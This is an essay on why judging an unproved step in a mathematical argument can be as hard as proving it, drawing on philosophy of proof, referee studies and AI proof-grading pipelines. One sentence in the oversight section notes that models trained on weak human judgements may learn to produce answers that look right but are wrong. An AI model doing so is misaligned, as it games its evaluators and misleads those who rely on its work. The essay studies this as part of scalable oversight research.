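# Why verifying an unproved claim can be as hard as proving it

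## Three kinds of asserted step and the critic who must judge them

Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, because each line of a finished proof comes with its reason. When a writer makes a claim without an argument, a reader who wants to know whether it holds may have to find the missing argument. Verifying the claim can then be as hard as proving it. Referees and teachers have always had this difficulty, and people who oversee AI systems now have it too, because those systems write long arguments that few people can check.

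A *step* is one inference in an argument, where the writer claims that a conclusion follows from what the argument has established so far. The *context* of a step is the premises, definitions and earlier results it may use. A step is sound if its conclusion follows from its context. A *critic* is a person or model that judges an argument and reports its flaws.

Suppose that a critic meets these steps in three different proofs about whole numbers, and that none of the writers adds a word of argument:

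- (A) Clearly, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 up.
- (B) Clearly, every prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares.
- (C) Clearly, every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes.

The three kinds of step look alike. Each is a short general statement about infinitely many numbers, and a critic naturally starts by testing small numbers.

| Claim | The first five cases |
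|---|---|
| A | 41, 43, 47, 53, 61 (all prime) |
| B | 5 = 1² + 2², 13 = 2² + 3², 17 = 1² + 4², 29 = 2² + 5², 37 = 1² + 6² |
| C | 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, 10 = 3 + 7, 12 = 5 + 7 |

A critic who stopped here would pass all three, and so would a more patient one who tried forty cases of each.

Claim A fails at the forty-first value, n = 40, where the formula gives 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41². The claim is an *explicit falsehood*, a step whose stated conclusion is false, and the number 40 is a *counterexample*, a specific case in which a general claim fails. The critic needs only that number and a line of arithmetic to reject the step, and anyone else needs only the same to confirm that the critic is right. Neither has to understand why the formula yields forty primes in a row before it fails, or what the writer was thinking.

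Claim B is true, so testing will never turn up a counterexample, but testing can't prove it either. Pierre de Fermat stated it in 1640, and Leonhard Euler proved it about a century later. A modern proof fits in a paragraph. Take a prime p = 4k + 1 and let m be the product of the numbers from 1 to 2k. Wilson's theorem (for a prime p, the product of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 is one less than a multiple of p) implies that m² + 1 is a multiple of p. Consider all pairs (a, b) of whole numbers between 0 and √p. There are more than p of these pairs but only p possible remainders when dividing a − mb by p, so two different pairs share a remainder. Subtracting one pair from the other gives x and y, not both zero and each smaller in size than √p, such that x − my is a multiple of p. Therefore x² + y² is also a multiple of p. It lies strictly between 0 and 2p, so it equals p.

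That paragraph is the *gap* in claim B. A gap is the argument missing between a step's context and its conclusion, and a critic who fills it unaided has done a *reconstruction*. The word "clearly" gives no hint of the product m or of counting pairs, so a critic who has never met the theorem would have to invent both, or something equally good. How much the critic must invent depends on the context. In a textbook that proved the two-square theorem ten pages earlier, claim B needs only a reference back.

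Claim C is Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody knows how to fill its gap. Christian Goldbach and Euler discussed it in letters in June 1742, and Euler called it "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it". By 2013 a distributed computer search had confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but there is still no proof and no counterexample. To say whether claim C is true, a critic would have to settle this open problem.

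The critic can say immediately and with complete confidence that the writer has not justified claim C. An *unjustified assertion* is a step, true or false, that a writer states with no argument or with an argument that does not establish it. By this definition claim A is also an unjustified assertion, but the critic can make the stronger complaint that it is an explicit falsehood.

A useful critic cannot just flag every step that lacks an argument, because every readable proof leaves things out. The proof of claim B above, for example, omits how Wilson's theorem implies the statement about m² + 1. (Each factor above 2k has the form p − j, which behaves like −j on division by p. There are 2k such factors, so the minus signs cancel and the whole product behaves like m².) A critic who rejected the proof for that omission would have to reject nearly everything that mathematicians publish. To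 tell a harmless omission from a fatal one, the critic needs some idea of whether the missing argument exists.

The thesis is that judging whether an unjustified step is sound *can be* as hard as proving its conclusion. Often it is easier, and two sentences are enough to fill the omission about Wilson's theorem. False claims can also be hard to catch. A critic who gave up on claim A at n = 39 would have missed the counterexample, though a flaw is easy to show once found. There can also be good evidence for a claim without a proof, and Euler was sure of Goldbach's conjecture without one. The thesis is narrower than the familiar question of whether checking a solution is easier than finding it, since that question assumes that the checker has a solution to look at. Complexity theorists call such an aid a certificate, meaning information, such as a complete proof, that lets a verifier confirm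 a claim quickly, and an unjustified step comes without one.

### Why overseers of AI systems turned to critics

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of what the models write, so the quality of those judgements limits the quality of the training. If people cannot properly check a model's answers, the model may learn to produce answers that look right but are wrong. Researchers call the problem of giving good feedback on work that people find hard to evaluate *scalable oversight*.

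Long mathematical arguments can be slow to judge. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of automatic proof-checkers, mathematical experts marked 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems, 1,860 steps in all. The work took more than 500 hours, or over 16 minutes a step, even though the experts had the official solutions. The strict standard must be part of the reason. A step had to be both correct and sufficiently supported, so a statement that X follows from Y earned no credit if the solution had not properly justified Y. Training a model involves far more solutions than experts could mark this way.

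Sometimes the author cannot follow the whole argument either. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude, and he conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The proof is written in code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so it cannot skip a step with "clearly". People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem, and press accounts differ on how far that has gone. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* said that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming it, whereas Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. Both could be right if the specialists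 certified only that the code passes. An argument in ordinary prose has no such program to check it, so its critic has to be a person or another model.

Models that write critiques for this purpose go back to work at OpenAI by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models on critiques written by people, and the main task was to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, rather than proofs. Human labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques. Labellers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. To test whether they were simply accepting bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Labellers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the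 time, against 27% for those without.

In their 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues assumed that judging a critique is simpler than judging the work it criticises, and this assumption is still in use. Their example was a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find. The assumption is surely right for an explicit falsehood. They also ran artificial tasks, which they chose partly because the critiques were easy to evaluate. In the addition task, a critique named a wrong digit. In a logic task, where the model had to satisfy several conditions at once, a critique named a condition that the answer failed to satisfy. These critiques work the same way as "try n = 40" does against claim A.

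Most of the model-written critiques of the summaries complained about something missing, as a critique of claim B or C would, but a labeller who reads that a summary omits the story's setting can check the story. When a critic complains that a proof omits the reason for a step, the labeller can confirm that the reason is not on the page, but has no fuller text to check for one. The 2022 results do not bear on whether such a reason exists.

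More recent critics check proofs step by step, and their designers have had to decide how to handle missing reasons. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop in which a model writes a solution to an olympiad problem, checks it under different instructions and lists its faults, then returns to its original role to revise it. The loop accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times. With each of three leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5), it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

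Huang and Yang's instructions to the checking model separate "critical errors" from "justification gaps". A critical error is a false statement or a logical fallacy, and the checker ignores whatever depends on it. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete. The checker must explain what is missing, assume that the conclusion is true, and check the rest of the proof. The instructions forbid it to fill the gap itself, which leaves that work to the model that made the claim.

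Under these rules, claim A is a critical error if the checker tries 40. Otherwise, the checker classifies claim A as a justification gap, like the other two, assumes all three are true and reads on. It can do this without determining that one is false, one is a theorem and one is an open problem. In the next round, the solver has to produce the missing arguments. A capable model could do so for claim B. For claim C it would presumably fail every time, and the loop would reject the proof. That is the right outcome, even though the loop would not have established whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

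Asking for the missing argument can also waste a model's limited supply of reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Huang and Yang found that proving even a trivial fact could take a few thousand tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had at most 32,768 for reasoning on a single query. A checker that demands a reason for everything can use these up on steps nobody doubted. Theirs sometimes reported gaps so close to trivial that, in their view, a mathematician would not count them as gaps.

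## What counts as a gap in an argument

A critic who writes "gap here" in a margin may mean that the conclusion is false, that it is true but does not follow, that the writer gave no argument for it, or that readers will be unable to work the argument out for themselves. These complaints answer four separate questions:

1. Is the conclusion true?
2. Does it follow from the context?
3. Does the page contain an argument that establishes it?
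4. Could the intended reader supply whatever is missing?

Here are the answers for claims A, B and C, where "clearly" is the only support and ordinary arithmetic is the context.

| Question | A (n² + n + 41 is always prime) | B (primes 4k + 1 are sums of two squares) | C (Goldbach's conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True? | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Follows from the context? | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Argument on the page? | No | No | No |
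| Could the reader supply it? | No, since none exists | A number theorist could, most students could not | Nobody has managed it yet |

The only question the critic can answer just by reading is whether the page contains an argument. The answer is no in all three columns, because nothing follows the word "clearly". (If the writer had given an argument, the critic would also have to check that it works, but would have something to check.) To answer the other questions, the critic must do some mathematics or remember someone else's. To judge what the reader could supply, the critic must also know who the reader is.

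Whether a statement is true and whether it follows from the context are separate questions, even in ordinary proofs. A writer who supposes that there are only finitely many primes, in order to refute the idea, derives that some prime is missing from the list of all primes. That conclusion is absurd, but the step is sound because it follows from the supposition. Conversely, "n is a multiple of 4, so n is a multiple of 8" is unsound even if n later turns out to be 24. Claim C might also be true without following from its context. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that the usual axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, leave some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Goldbach's conjecture might be one of them, though nobody has shown that it is.

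So far, "gap" has meant any missing argument, harmless or not. Mathematicians often use the word only for omissions that count against a proof, and philosophers have found it hard to say which omissions do.

### Sorting gaps by what the writer had in mind

In *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis compared what a mathematician writes down with the proof the mathematician has in mind, and defined three kinds of gap. Hamami quotes and then reworks this influential classification in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*.

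A writer leaves an *inferential gap* when the sequence of propositions they intend as a proof is not a proof. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which one of Kempe's recolouring steps fails. The theorem is still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer.

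A writer leaves an *enthymematic gap* by omitting steps that he or she has in mind. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part.) The proof of claim B in the previous section has such a gap because it doesn't explain how Wilson's theorem implies the statement about m² + 1.

A writer leaves an *untraversed gap* when they have not tried to verify directly that every proposition in the sequence follows from earlier ones by a basic mathematical inference. "The other case is similar" leaves such a gap if the writer never worked through the other case, even though it may well be similar. If it isn't, the writer has left an inferential gap too.

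Hamami describes these gaps as three kinds of failure. An inferential gap is a failure of evaluation, because the writer mistook something for a justification. An untraversed gap is a failure of performance, because the writer never carried out the inference. An enthymematic gap is only a failure of communication. Hamami's conditions for this last kind are stricter than the definition he quotes. The writer must have verified the omitted inferences, and others in the field must be able to reconstruct them easily from common background knowledge.

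Fermat's note on his last theorem shows the effect of that addition. In about 1637 he wrote in the margin of a book that no power higher than the second is the sum of two like powers, and that he had a marvellous proof which the margin was too small to hold. If he did have a proof, he left an enthymematic gap by Fallis's definition but not by Hamami's, because nobody could reconstruct the proof from what mathematicians then knew. Andrew Wiles published the first accepted proof in 1995, using methods that Fermat could not have known. Most historians think that Fermat was mistaken, in which case the gap was inferential.

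The critic has only the note, which would be worded the same in either case. The classification explains well how gaps come about, but it is of limited help to a critic because it depends on facts about the writer that aren't on the page. For example, "Clearly, every prime of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares" could come from someone who knows the proof, someone who half remembers the theorem, or someone who has an incorrect proof they haven't shown.

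### Defining gaps by formal derivation

One approach defines a gap by logic alone, without reference to the writer. A *formal derivation* is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by an explicit rule, so a machine can check it. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) describes a "standard view" on which a doubt about a proof is ultimately a doubt about whether anyone could translate it into a formal derivation. The view owes much to Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, who described finishing such a translation as "an exercise of patience (though doubtless a very tedious one)".

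Hamami had already tried to define a gap using this idea in the earlier paper. Under this definition, a step has a gap whenever the writer has not written out a formal derivation for it. The definition is far too broad, because it implies that nearly every published proof is full of gaps, including proofs that no mathematician would complain about.

If we instead say that a step has a gap only if no formal derivation of its conclusion exists, we count too few gaps. Hamami's example is the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. Jeremy Avigad and colleagues had used Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, to derive the theorem from the axioms. Since a derivation exists, an "argument" that lists the axioms and then states the theorem would have no gap under this definition. By the same reasoning, "clearly, B" would be a complete proof of claim B,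 and whether "clearly, C" is a complete proof of claim C would depend on an open problem.

Bourbaki's remark suggests a compromise, in which a step has a gap unless someone could *routinely* produce the derivation. Hamami thinks this is closest to what defenders of the standard view have in mind, and objects only that nobody has defined "routinely" precisely. People who turn ordinary proofs into machine-checked ones have found that doing so is almost never routine.

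Software has improved a good deal since he wrote, but Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) write in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formalising research mathematics can still take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. It would also be awkward to define "routine" as whatever current programs can do, because an old proof would then lose some of its gaps with every new release, although nobody had changed the text.

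Hamami objects more generally that a fixed test such as formal derivation cannot account for historical changes in what counts as a gap, because it gives the same result in every century. In the first proposition of the *Elements*, Euclid builds an equilateral triangle on a line by drawing a circle around each end and taking a point where the circles cross. None of his postulates guarantees that they cross, and the reader sees it from the figure. Modern mathematicians call inferences of this kind gaps, though many generations of careful readers took them as the model of rigour.

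A defender of the standard view could answer that the gap was always there and the Greeks missed it. This answer is fair if a gap is a purely logical defect, but less convincing if a gap is a step that the writer owed the reader but left out, since Euclid's readers accepted the figure as part of the argument.

### What an inference has besides premises and a conclusion

Hamami's own proposal builds on the work of the logician Dag Prawitz, who treats an inference as something a person does. The reasoner starts with *grounds*, or justifications, for the premises and performs an *operation* on those grounds to obtain a ground for the conclusion. The inference is valid if the premises actually have those grounds and the operation produces a ground for the conclusion.

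Proof by mathematical induction is his main illustration. The reasoner has a ground for a statement about 0 and a method that turns a ground for the statement about any number n into a ground for the statement about n + 1. The operation is to start at 0 and apply the method n times, which yields a ground for the statement about n, whatever n is.

Hamami identifies a mathematical inference by its premises, its conclusion and its operation. What counts as a ground depends on the mathematical practice, so Euclid's figures could supply grounds in his practice but not in ours. This account also explains why checking many cases by computer does not settle Goldbach's conjecture. Number theorists do reason from many checked cases to a belief about all cases, but in their practice this operation does not yield a conclusive ground.

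On this account, the flaw in a bare assertion such as "clearly, B" is that the writer has supplied a conclusion and, at least tacitly, premises, but no operation. A critic who wants to check whether the operation is a good one must first find one.

The proposal leaves some vagueness. Mathematicians argued over whether Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof supplied a ground for the four-colour theorem, and Hamami takes the dispute as a sign that the standards were unsettled. His condition that others can "easily" reconstruct an omitted argument also seems about as imprecise as the "routinely" he objected to. One advantage of his condition is that it refers to the people in a field, so one can ask them whether it is met.

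### Which omissions referees accept

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests that a gap in a proof is acceptable if the relevant experts can see it and still find the proof convincing. Eight mathematicians interviewed about how they referee papers gave answers that fit this view. A referee may even ask for more gaps by telling an author to cut detail from the straightforward parts. This tolerance has limits, since refereeing also reduces some kinds of deliberate gap in published proofs. Eight people is a small sample, and they may referee a difficult manuscript differently from how they describe their habits.

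Applying this standard takes skill. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals, calls it "surprisingly difficult" to check whether an argument amounts to a proof. People can disagree during peer review about whether a paper has substantial gaps. Authors have to learn the standard too. *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, a case study by Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen, describes a doctoral student and his supervisor who spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft. The student knew the subject well and could present it, but he had not yet written a research paper for mathematicians.

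Easwaran's suggestion is part of his stricter thesis that any acceptable proof must be *transferable*. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* defines a proof as transferable if a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem from the text and prior knowledge alone. The "clearly" version of claim B might pass with an expert who already knows how to prove the theorem, so whether a proof is transferable depends heavily on what counts as prior knowledge.

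Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell point out that mathematicians also accept some proofs that contain mistakes. D'Alessandro calls a proof *fixable* if other experts can correct its mistakes without developing significant new mathematics. Under both ideas, whether a defect matters depends on what a competent reader could do about it.

### The rules people write for AI graders

A human referee can rely on a trained sense of which steps are obvious, but someone using a language model as a grader has to put into words at least part of the standard for what counts as obvious.

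Huang and Yang divide faults into critical errors and justification gaps. One of their examples of a critical error is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. A single counterexample refutes this, since 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, but 5 − 3 = 2 is not greater than 4 − 0 = 4. Justification gaps have no such quick test. Huang and Yang divide them into major and minor ones, and a proof fails if the solver cannot repair a major gap. They concede that minor gaps "may not even be well defined", because what looks like a gap may only be concise writing.

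In their scheme, a gap is serious if it is hard to repair. The checking model cannot test this directly because it is not allowed to attempt a repair.

Barkallah and colleagues draw finer distinctions. In their method a model first rewrites a proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, and a grader then examines the modules one at a time. In the version for competition problems and published research papers, a grader that rejects a module must put the fault into exactly one of three classes:

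- A *genuine gap* is a step without justification that a small amount of work cannot mend. It is not obviously true to an expert, and closing it would take "a substantive new argument".
- An *acceptable elision* also lacks justification, but the step is correct, and either an expert would find it obvious or it needs no explicit argument.
- A *local repair* is a step with an incorrect justification that a little work can put right, for example by fixing a sign or citing the right lemma.

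The omission about Wilson's theorem is surely acceptable, and "clearly, C" is a gap. Claim B is harder to classify, and two careful graders could disagree about it. Its proof takes only a paragraph, but it needs two ideas that few readers would think of, and an expert may know the theorem well without finding it obvious.

Claim A fits the scheme badly because none of the classes is meant for false claims. The closest is probably "genuine gap". But if the rest of the proof uses the formula only for n below 40, changing "every whole number" to "every whole number below 40" fixes the proof, and the error counts as a "local repair" instead. To choose between these classes, the grader has to check both the claim and how later steps use it.

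For a further test, on AI-written solutions to research problems, Barkallah and colleagues dropped the three classes and told the grader to try to fill each gap itself before reporting a missing justification. It could use the context, the results already established and standard knowledge. It could report the step if the proof depended on a false claim there, or if the repair would take a substantive new idea, a nontrivial result or a definition that the material did not supply. A repair that added an assumption or weakened the conclusion did not count. When the grader filled a gap, it wrote down its reasoning so that a reviewer could check it.

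The rewriting model may not invent a reason that the author did not give, so where the author merely asserted something, the model can enter "None" as the proof. The grader treats "None" as a legitimate empty proof and accepts it if the grader can fill the gap within the same limits. This comes close to the definition that made a bare theorem its own proof. Barkallah and colleagues add the safeguard that a standard fact needs no justification only if it is not the crux of what the module asserts. It is not obvious how a grader should treat "clearly, B" under these instructions, because the well-known theorem that could fill the gap is also the whole assertion.

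A final check in the same system needs much less mathematics because it only tests whether the author wrote down the reasoning. Another model call compares each reported fault with the author's original text. It may dismiss a fault only by quoting the passage that gives the supposedly missing reasoning, and it may not question the grader's mathematics.

Another approach is to make an assumption about the writer. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reprints the grading instructions of the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with human marks. Under those instructions, a proof may skip a step that follows "without much reasoning or manual work", but it fails if it calls a step trivial when a little reasoning does not make it obvious. Because the writing model was told not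 to skip steps, the grader is to assume that it does not know how to derive any step it calls trivial. Applying Fallis's classification requires knowing what the writer had in mind, and this assumption removes the need to find out. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a grader's accuracy varied substantially with its instructions.

Human referees also complain about bare assertions in model-written proofs. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set research problems from their own work and referee the solutions that AI systems produce. Barkallah and colleagues compiled 24 errors that referees reported in its second round. One error concerns a claim about tropical linear spaces, which are geometric objects built from a simplified arithmetic. The AI system wrote that one relation "is precisely" the required one, and a referee objected that it gave no calculation or argument for this.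 Any reader could see that the calculation was missing, but it took a mathematician to judge that the proof needed one.

These rules differ in how much they allow and in who has to attempt the repair, but each separates harmless omissions from serious ones at least partly by how much work they would take to fill. To call a gap serious is therefore to claim that no short, easy argument would fill it. Sometimes the critic already knows this, as when a proof says "clearly" and then asserts Goldbach's conjecture. But when a new proof omits the argument for an unfamiliar lemma, the critic may have to try to prove the lemma just to find out whether to report the gap. Success within a minute or two shows that the omission was harmless, but a failed attempt does not show that the gap is serious, because the critic may have missed an easy argument.

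## The argument that judging a bare assertion means proving it

The idea that a critic has to look for the missing proof rests on four premises:

1. To call a step sound, the critic needs grounds for thinking that its conclusion follows from its context.
2. The text supplies no such grounds, since the writer merely asserted the conclusion.
3. So the critic must supply them.
4. Grounds good enough for the verdict amount to a proof.

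If all four are right, calling a bare assertion sound costs the critic as much as proving it.

A critic who has never seen claim B, about primes and sums of two squares, can confirm it only by ruling out every exception. Any argument that does this is a proof, either the one in the paragraph about Wilson's theorem and pairs of numbers or a different one.

W. V. Quine wrote that mathematicians find proofs by insight and good fortune, after which other mathematicians can check them. The philosopher Imre Lakatos replied that finding a mistake in an ordinary proof takes "as much insight and luck as to hit on a proof". Greiffenhagen (2024) recounts this exchange in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*. Lakatos was talking about proofs that someone has written out, and as a general rule his claim must be too strong, because a computer can check a fully formal proof without any insight.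 His claim is more plausible when a proof gives no reason for a step.

### Rejecting a step without judging it

The first premise is about the verdict "sound", but a critic can instead reject the step as unjustified.

In *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, an analysis of everyday arguments, Grennan (1994) notes that anyone who argues "P, so C" makes three claims: that P is true, that C is true, and that if P is true then C is true. The speaker states the first two but not the third, which Grennan calls the *inference claim*. In his example, "The stone was an emerald, so the stone was green", the inference claim is that if the stone was an emerald, it was green. A critic who calls a step sound accepts its inference claim, but one who calls it unjustified declines to judge whether that claim is true. Someone who knows nothing about gems could reasonably ask why an emerald has to be green,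 without suspecting that it might be red.

Referees often stop at this point. In one of the 100 technical reports that Greiffenhagen collected, a referee says that a proof has a gap and adds, "I don't know how serious it is." Another referee could not follow one step in the proof of a theorem, thought the theorem might well be correct, and asked for the authors' argument. The same referee warned that if the argument failed, one of the paper's main results would fail too. The word "unjustified" could therefore mean either that a sentence was missing or that the paper was ruined.

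The question can stay open for a long time. One mathematician Greiffenhagen interviewed had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they both believed was wrong, but they had not found a mistake. An editor who could get nobody to give an opinion on another paper eventually learned why at a party. Specialists doubted the result but hadn't found a mistake either. In such cases, the author is sure there is a proof, the referee is not, and neither can convince the other.

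Rejecting a sound step also does harm. One referee, reading a paper for the second time, wrote "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" and agreed that the result was straightforward to verify, but the authors had already gone through a round of revision. Authors who fill one gap sometimes change other parts of the paper and introduce a new problem. After two or three rounds, an editor may give up on a paper because the referee still can't tell whether it is correct.

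An experiment by Weber (2008), reported in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gives a rough idea of how many good steps a strict critic would reject. Eight research mathematicians thought aloud while they judged eight short arguments in number theory, four of them student exercises and four at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. In total, the mathematicians had 225 reasonable opportunities to judge an assertion.

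| What the mathematician did | Number of times |
|---|---|
| Accepted the assertion at once | 122 |
| Was unsure, then found a reason to accept it | 77 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

A stricter critic who rejected every assertion that these readers did not accept at once would have made 103 rejections, and 77 of them, about three in four, would have been of steps that the readers later accepted. A few of those 77 may have deserved rejection, since the readers could be wrong. But anyone who wanted a list of real faults would still have to work out which of the 103 rejections were right, which is the work the critic avoided.

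A critic can avoid having to prove a step by declining to say whether it is sound. This is reasonable when the author can answer, or when a false alarm does little harm. It doesn't help someone who needs to know whether to rely on the result.

### What the reader has to supply

The second premise, that the text supplies no grounds, is true to some degree of every argument. Suppose the writer of "P, so C" adds the inference claim as a premise, giving "P; if P then C; so C." Grennan points out that this new argument has its own inference claim, that C is true if both P and "if P then C" are true. Adding that claim as a premise produces another argument with another inference claim, and so on without end. In 1895 Lewis Carroll wrote a comic dialogue about the same regress, in which a tortoise has Achilles write down one such premise after another.

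Every reader therefore has to supply some of the reasoning. In "P; if P then C; so C" the reader supplies so little that nobody notices doing it. But the premise "if P then C" doesn't help a critic who doubts that C follows from P, because it only repeats the claim in doubt. For example, a writer could argue for Goldbach's conjecture by adding the premise "if the rules of arithmetic hold, then every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes", and the conjecture would still be unproved.

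In 2005, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock described what a reader has to contribute in a real proof. In Weber's later summary, the reader first works out which earlier statements the writer is using to support a new one, and then which general principle, which they call the *warrant*, leads from the earlier statements to the new one. When the writer has not stated the warrant, the reader must infer it and then judge whether it is a valid principle that the reader's mathematical community would accept.

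The step "5 is prime, so 2⁵ − 1 is prime" has a true premise and a true conclusion, since 2⁵ − 1 is 31. Its warrant is probably that 2ᵖ − 1 is prime whenever p is prime. This holds for 2, 3, 5 and 7, which give 3, 7, 31 and 127, but fails for 11, because 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89. A critic can find this flaw by inferring the warrant and testing it, but not by checking only whether the two statements are true.

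Weber and Alcock based this account on theory rather than on observing skilled readers, and many readers do not follow it in practice. In a separate study, they gave a flawed proof in real analysis (the theory behind calculus) to 13 mathematics undergraduates. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason.

Professional mathematicians do infer warrants, as one of the student exercises in Weber's experiment shows. The exercise was to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The purported proof went straight from n × n = 3x to "Thus, 3|n", meaning that 3 divides n. All eight mathematicians recognized the missing fact, that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors, but they disagreed about whether the proof was valid. Five called it invalid, two called it valid and one would not say, and most of the eight had reservations.

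The mathematicians had difficulty because they didn't know what the student was allowed to assume. One reasoned that the class could not have seen the theorem about primes yet, because the exercise would be silly if it had. Another said that the proof was fine if the student had seen the theorem, but otherwise might not be a proof. Finding the missing argument took moments, but they still had no verdict because nobody had told them the context.

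Designers of automatic checkers face the same difficulty. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) allows a step to use unwritten statements if they follow validly from the context. The checking model has to determine which statements qualify from the surrounding discussion and from what mathematicians in the field take for granted.

### Grounds from a citation, from trust or from the author

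The third premise, that the critic must supply the grounds, holds only if the critic cannot get them elsewhere, and human critics usually can.

A citation is the simplest alternative. If the writer of claim B had added "by Fermat's two-square theorem", the critic could look the theorem up and confirm that it applies. The critic would not have to find a proof, but would be relying on somebody having checked the source. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees was listening to a doctoral student present a result when he realised that it could not be true. The student had checked all his own computations, and they were correct, but he had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. Some journals refuse papers that depend on unpublished results, which at least means that a referee has probably looked at each result a paper relies on.

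Trust in the author can also take the place of an argument. Four of the eight mathematicians in Weber's experiment said that they were more inclined to assume a dubious assertion was wrong if a student had written it, and that they would look harder for a reason it was true if a colleague had. One conceded that this might be unfair, but said that giving every student the same benefit of the doubt would mean never finishing the grading.

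Referees treat papers much the same way. Editors told Greiffenhagen that a paper by someone with a good record gets a lighter check than one by a new PhD, and one said the system would break down if every paper had to meet an equally strict standard. This trust has limits, because referees look more closely when an expert in one area publishes in another, and some authors have a reputation for sloppy papers.

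Such trust is sensible, but it is least reliable where a critic would most like to use it. Several editors warned about technical papers by good mathematicians in which everyone believes the conclusions but the proof is wrong in some deep and subtle way. An author who writes "clearly" has seen no difficulty, but an author making a mistake sees none either. Even when the trust is well placed, it gives the critic a reason to believe the step but no idea how to prove it. The mathematician Ralph Boas joked that if Salomon Bochner called something obvious, you could figure it out in half an hour, whereas if John von Neumann did, you could prove it in three months if you were a genius.

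The critic can also ask the author for the missing argument. An author who already has it may need only a paragraph to write it down, and the critic can then check it like any other written argument. Referees routinely make this request, and authors can often satisfy it by writing more carefully. Some proposals for debate between AI systems make the request a formal rule. Asking works less well if the author is unavailable or mistaken, or if the reply contains another unexplained step.

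The argument therefore applies most directly when a critic works alone, the claim is new, and its writer has no track record and cannot be asked about it. Few referees are in that position, but a model often is when it has to grade a single solution from another model and cannot ask for more.

### Evidence short of a proof

The fourth premise says that adequate grounds amount to a proof. If it described how mathematicians read, then a mathematician who was unsure about a step would accept it only after proving it. Weber could check this against the 77 occasions when his readers were unsure at first and then satisfied themselves:

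| How the reader became satisfied | Number of times |
|---|---|
| Wrote or spoke what was essentially a proof of the step | 15 |
| Gave an informal reason and left out substantial details | 33 |
| Relied on examples | 19 |
| Did something that fitted no category | 10 |

Two readers checked the same step in a proof, which was that n is not a perfect square. The proof had assumed that n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. One reader wrote an odd number as 2k + 1 and squared it to get 4(k² + k) + 1. The square of an odd number therefore always leaves remainder 1, so n, which is odd, can't be a square. The other reader squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, noticed that the remainders were always 0 or 1, tried 24 as a further test and accepted the step. The second reader judged the step correctly without proving it, even though the proof takes only one line.

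In seven of the 19 uses of examples, the reader worked through one case and saw why every other case would go the same way, which is essentially a proof without the formal notation. In the other 12, the reader spotted a pattern, looked for a counterexample without finding one, or just tried a single number. One mathematician had to judge whether 3 raised to an even power, plus 1, always leaves remainder 2 on division by 8. He computed 3² + 1 = 10, said that it seemed fine and read on. The claim is true because 3² is one more than a multiple of 8, so every power of it is too, but nothing in the transcript suggests that he had this in mind.

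A defender of the fourth premise could reply that these readers never reached the verdict "sound", only something more like "probably right, so carry on". Weber considers this possibility, and he did not ask his readers how certain they were. I think the reply is fair, and it shows that the work needed to reach a verdict depends on how sure the critic has to be. Claim A shows the risk of settling for less certainty, since it holds in forty cases before it first fails. Weber's readers had some protection because they knew the subject well enough to tell when examples were a good guide. One of them, a topologist, said that he would not normally rely on examples but did so here because they suited number theory.

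Weaker evidence was not always available. One of the harder arguments was a correct proof from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, and four of the eight mathematicians could not tell whether one of its assertions was justified. Three of them declined to judge the proof, and the other called it "probably valid" but wanted more time. The proof was at undergraduate level, but none of the eight did research in number theory or spent more than 20 minutes on a proof, so a specialist with more time might have done better.

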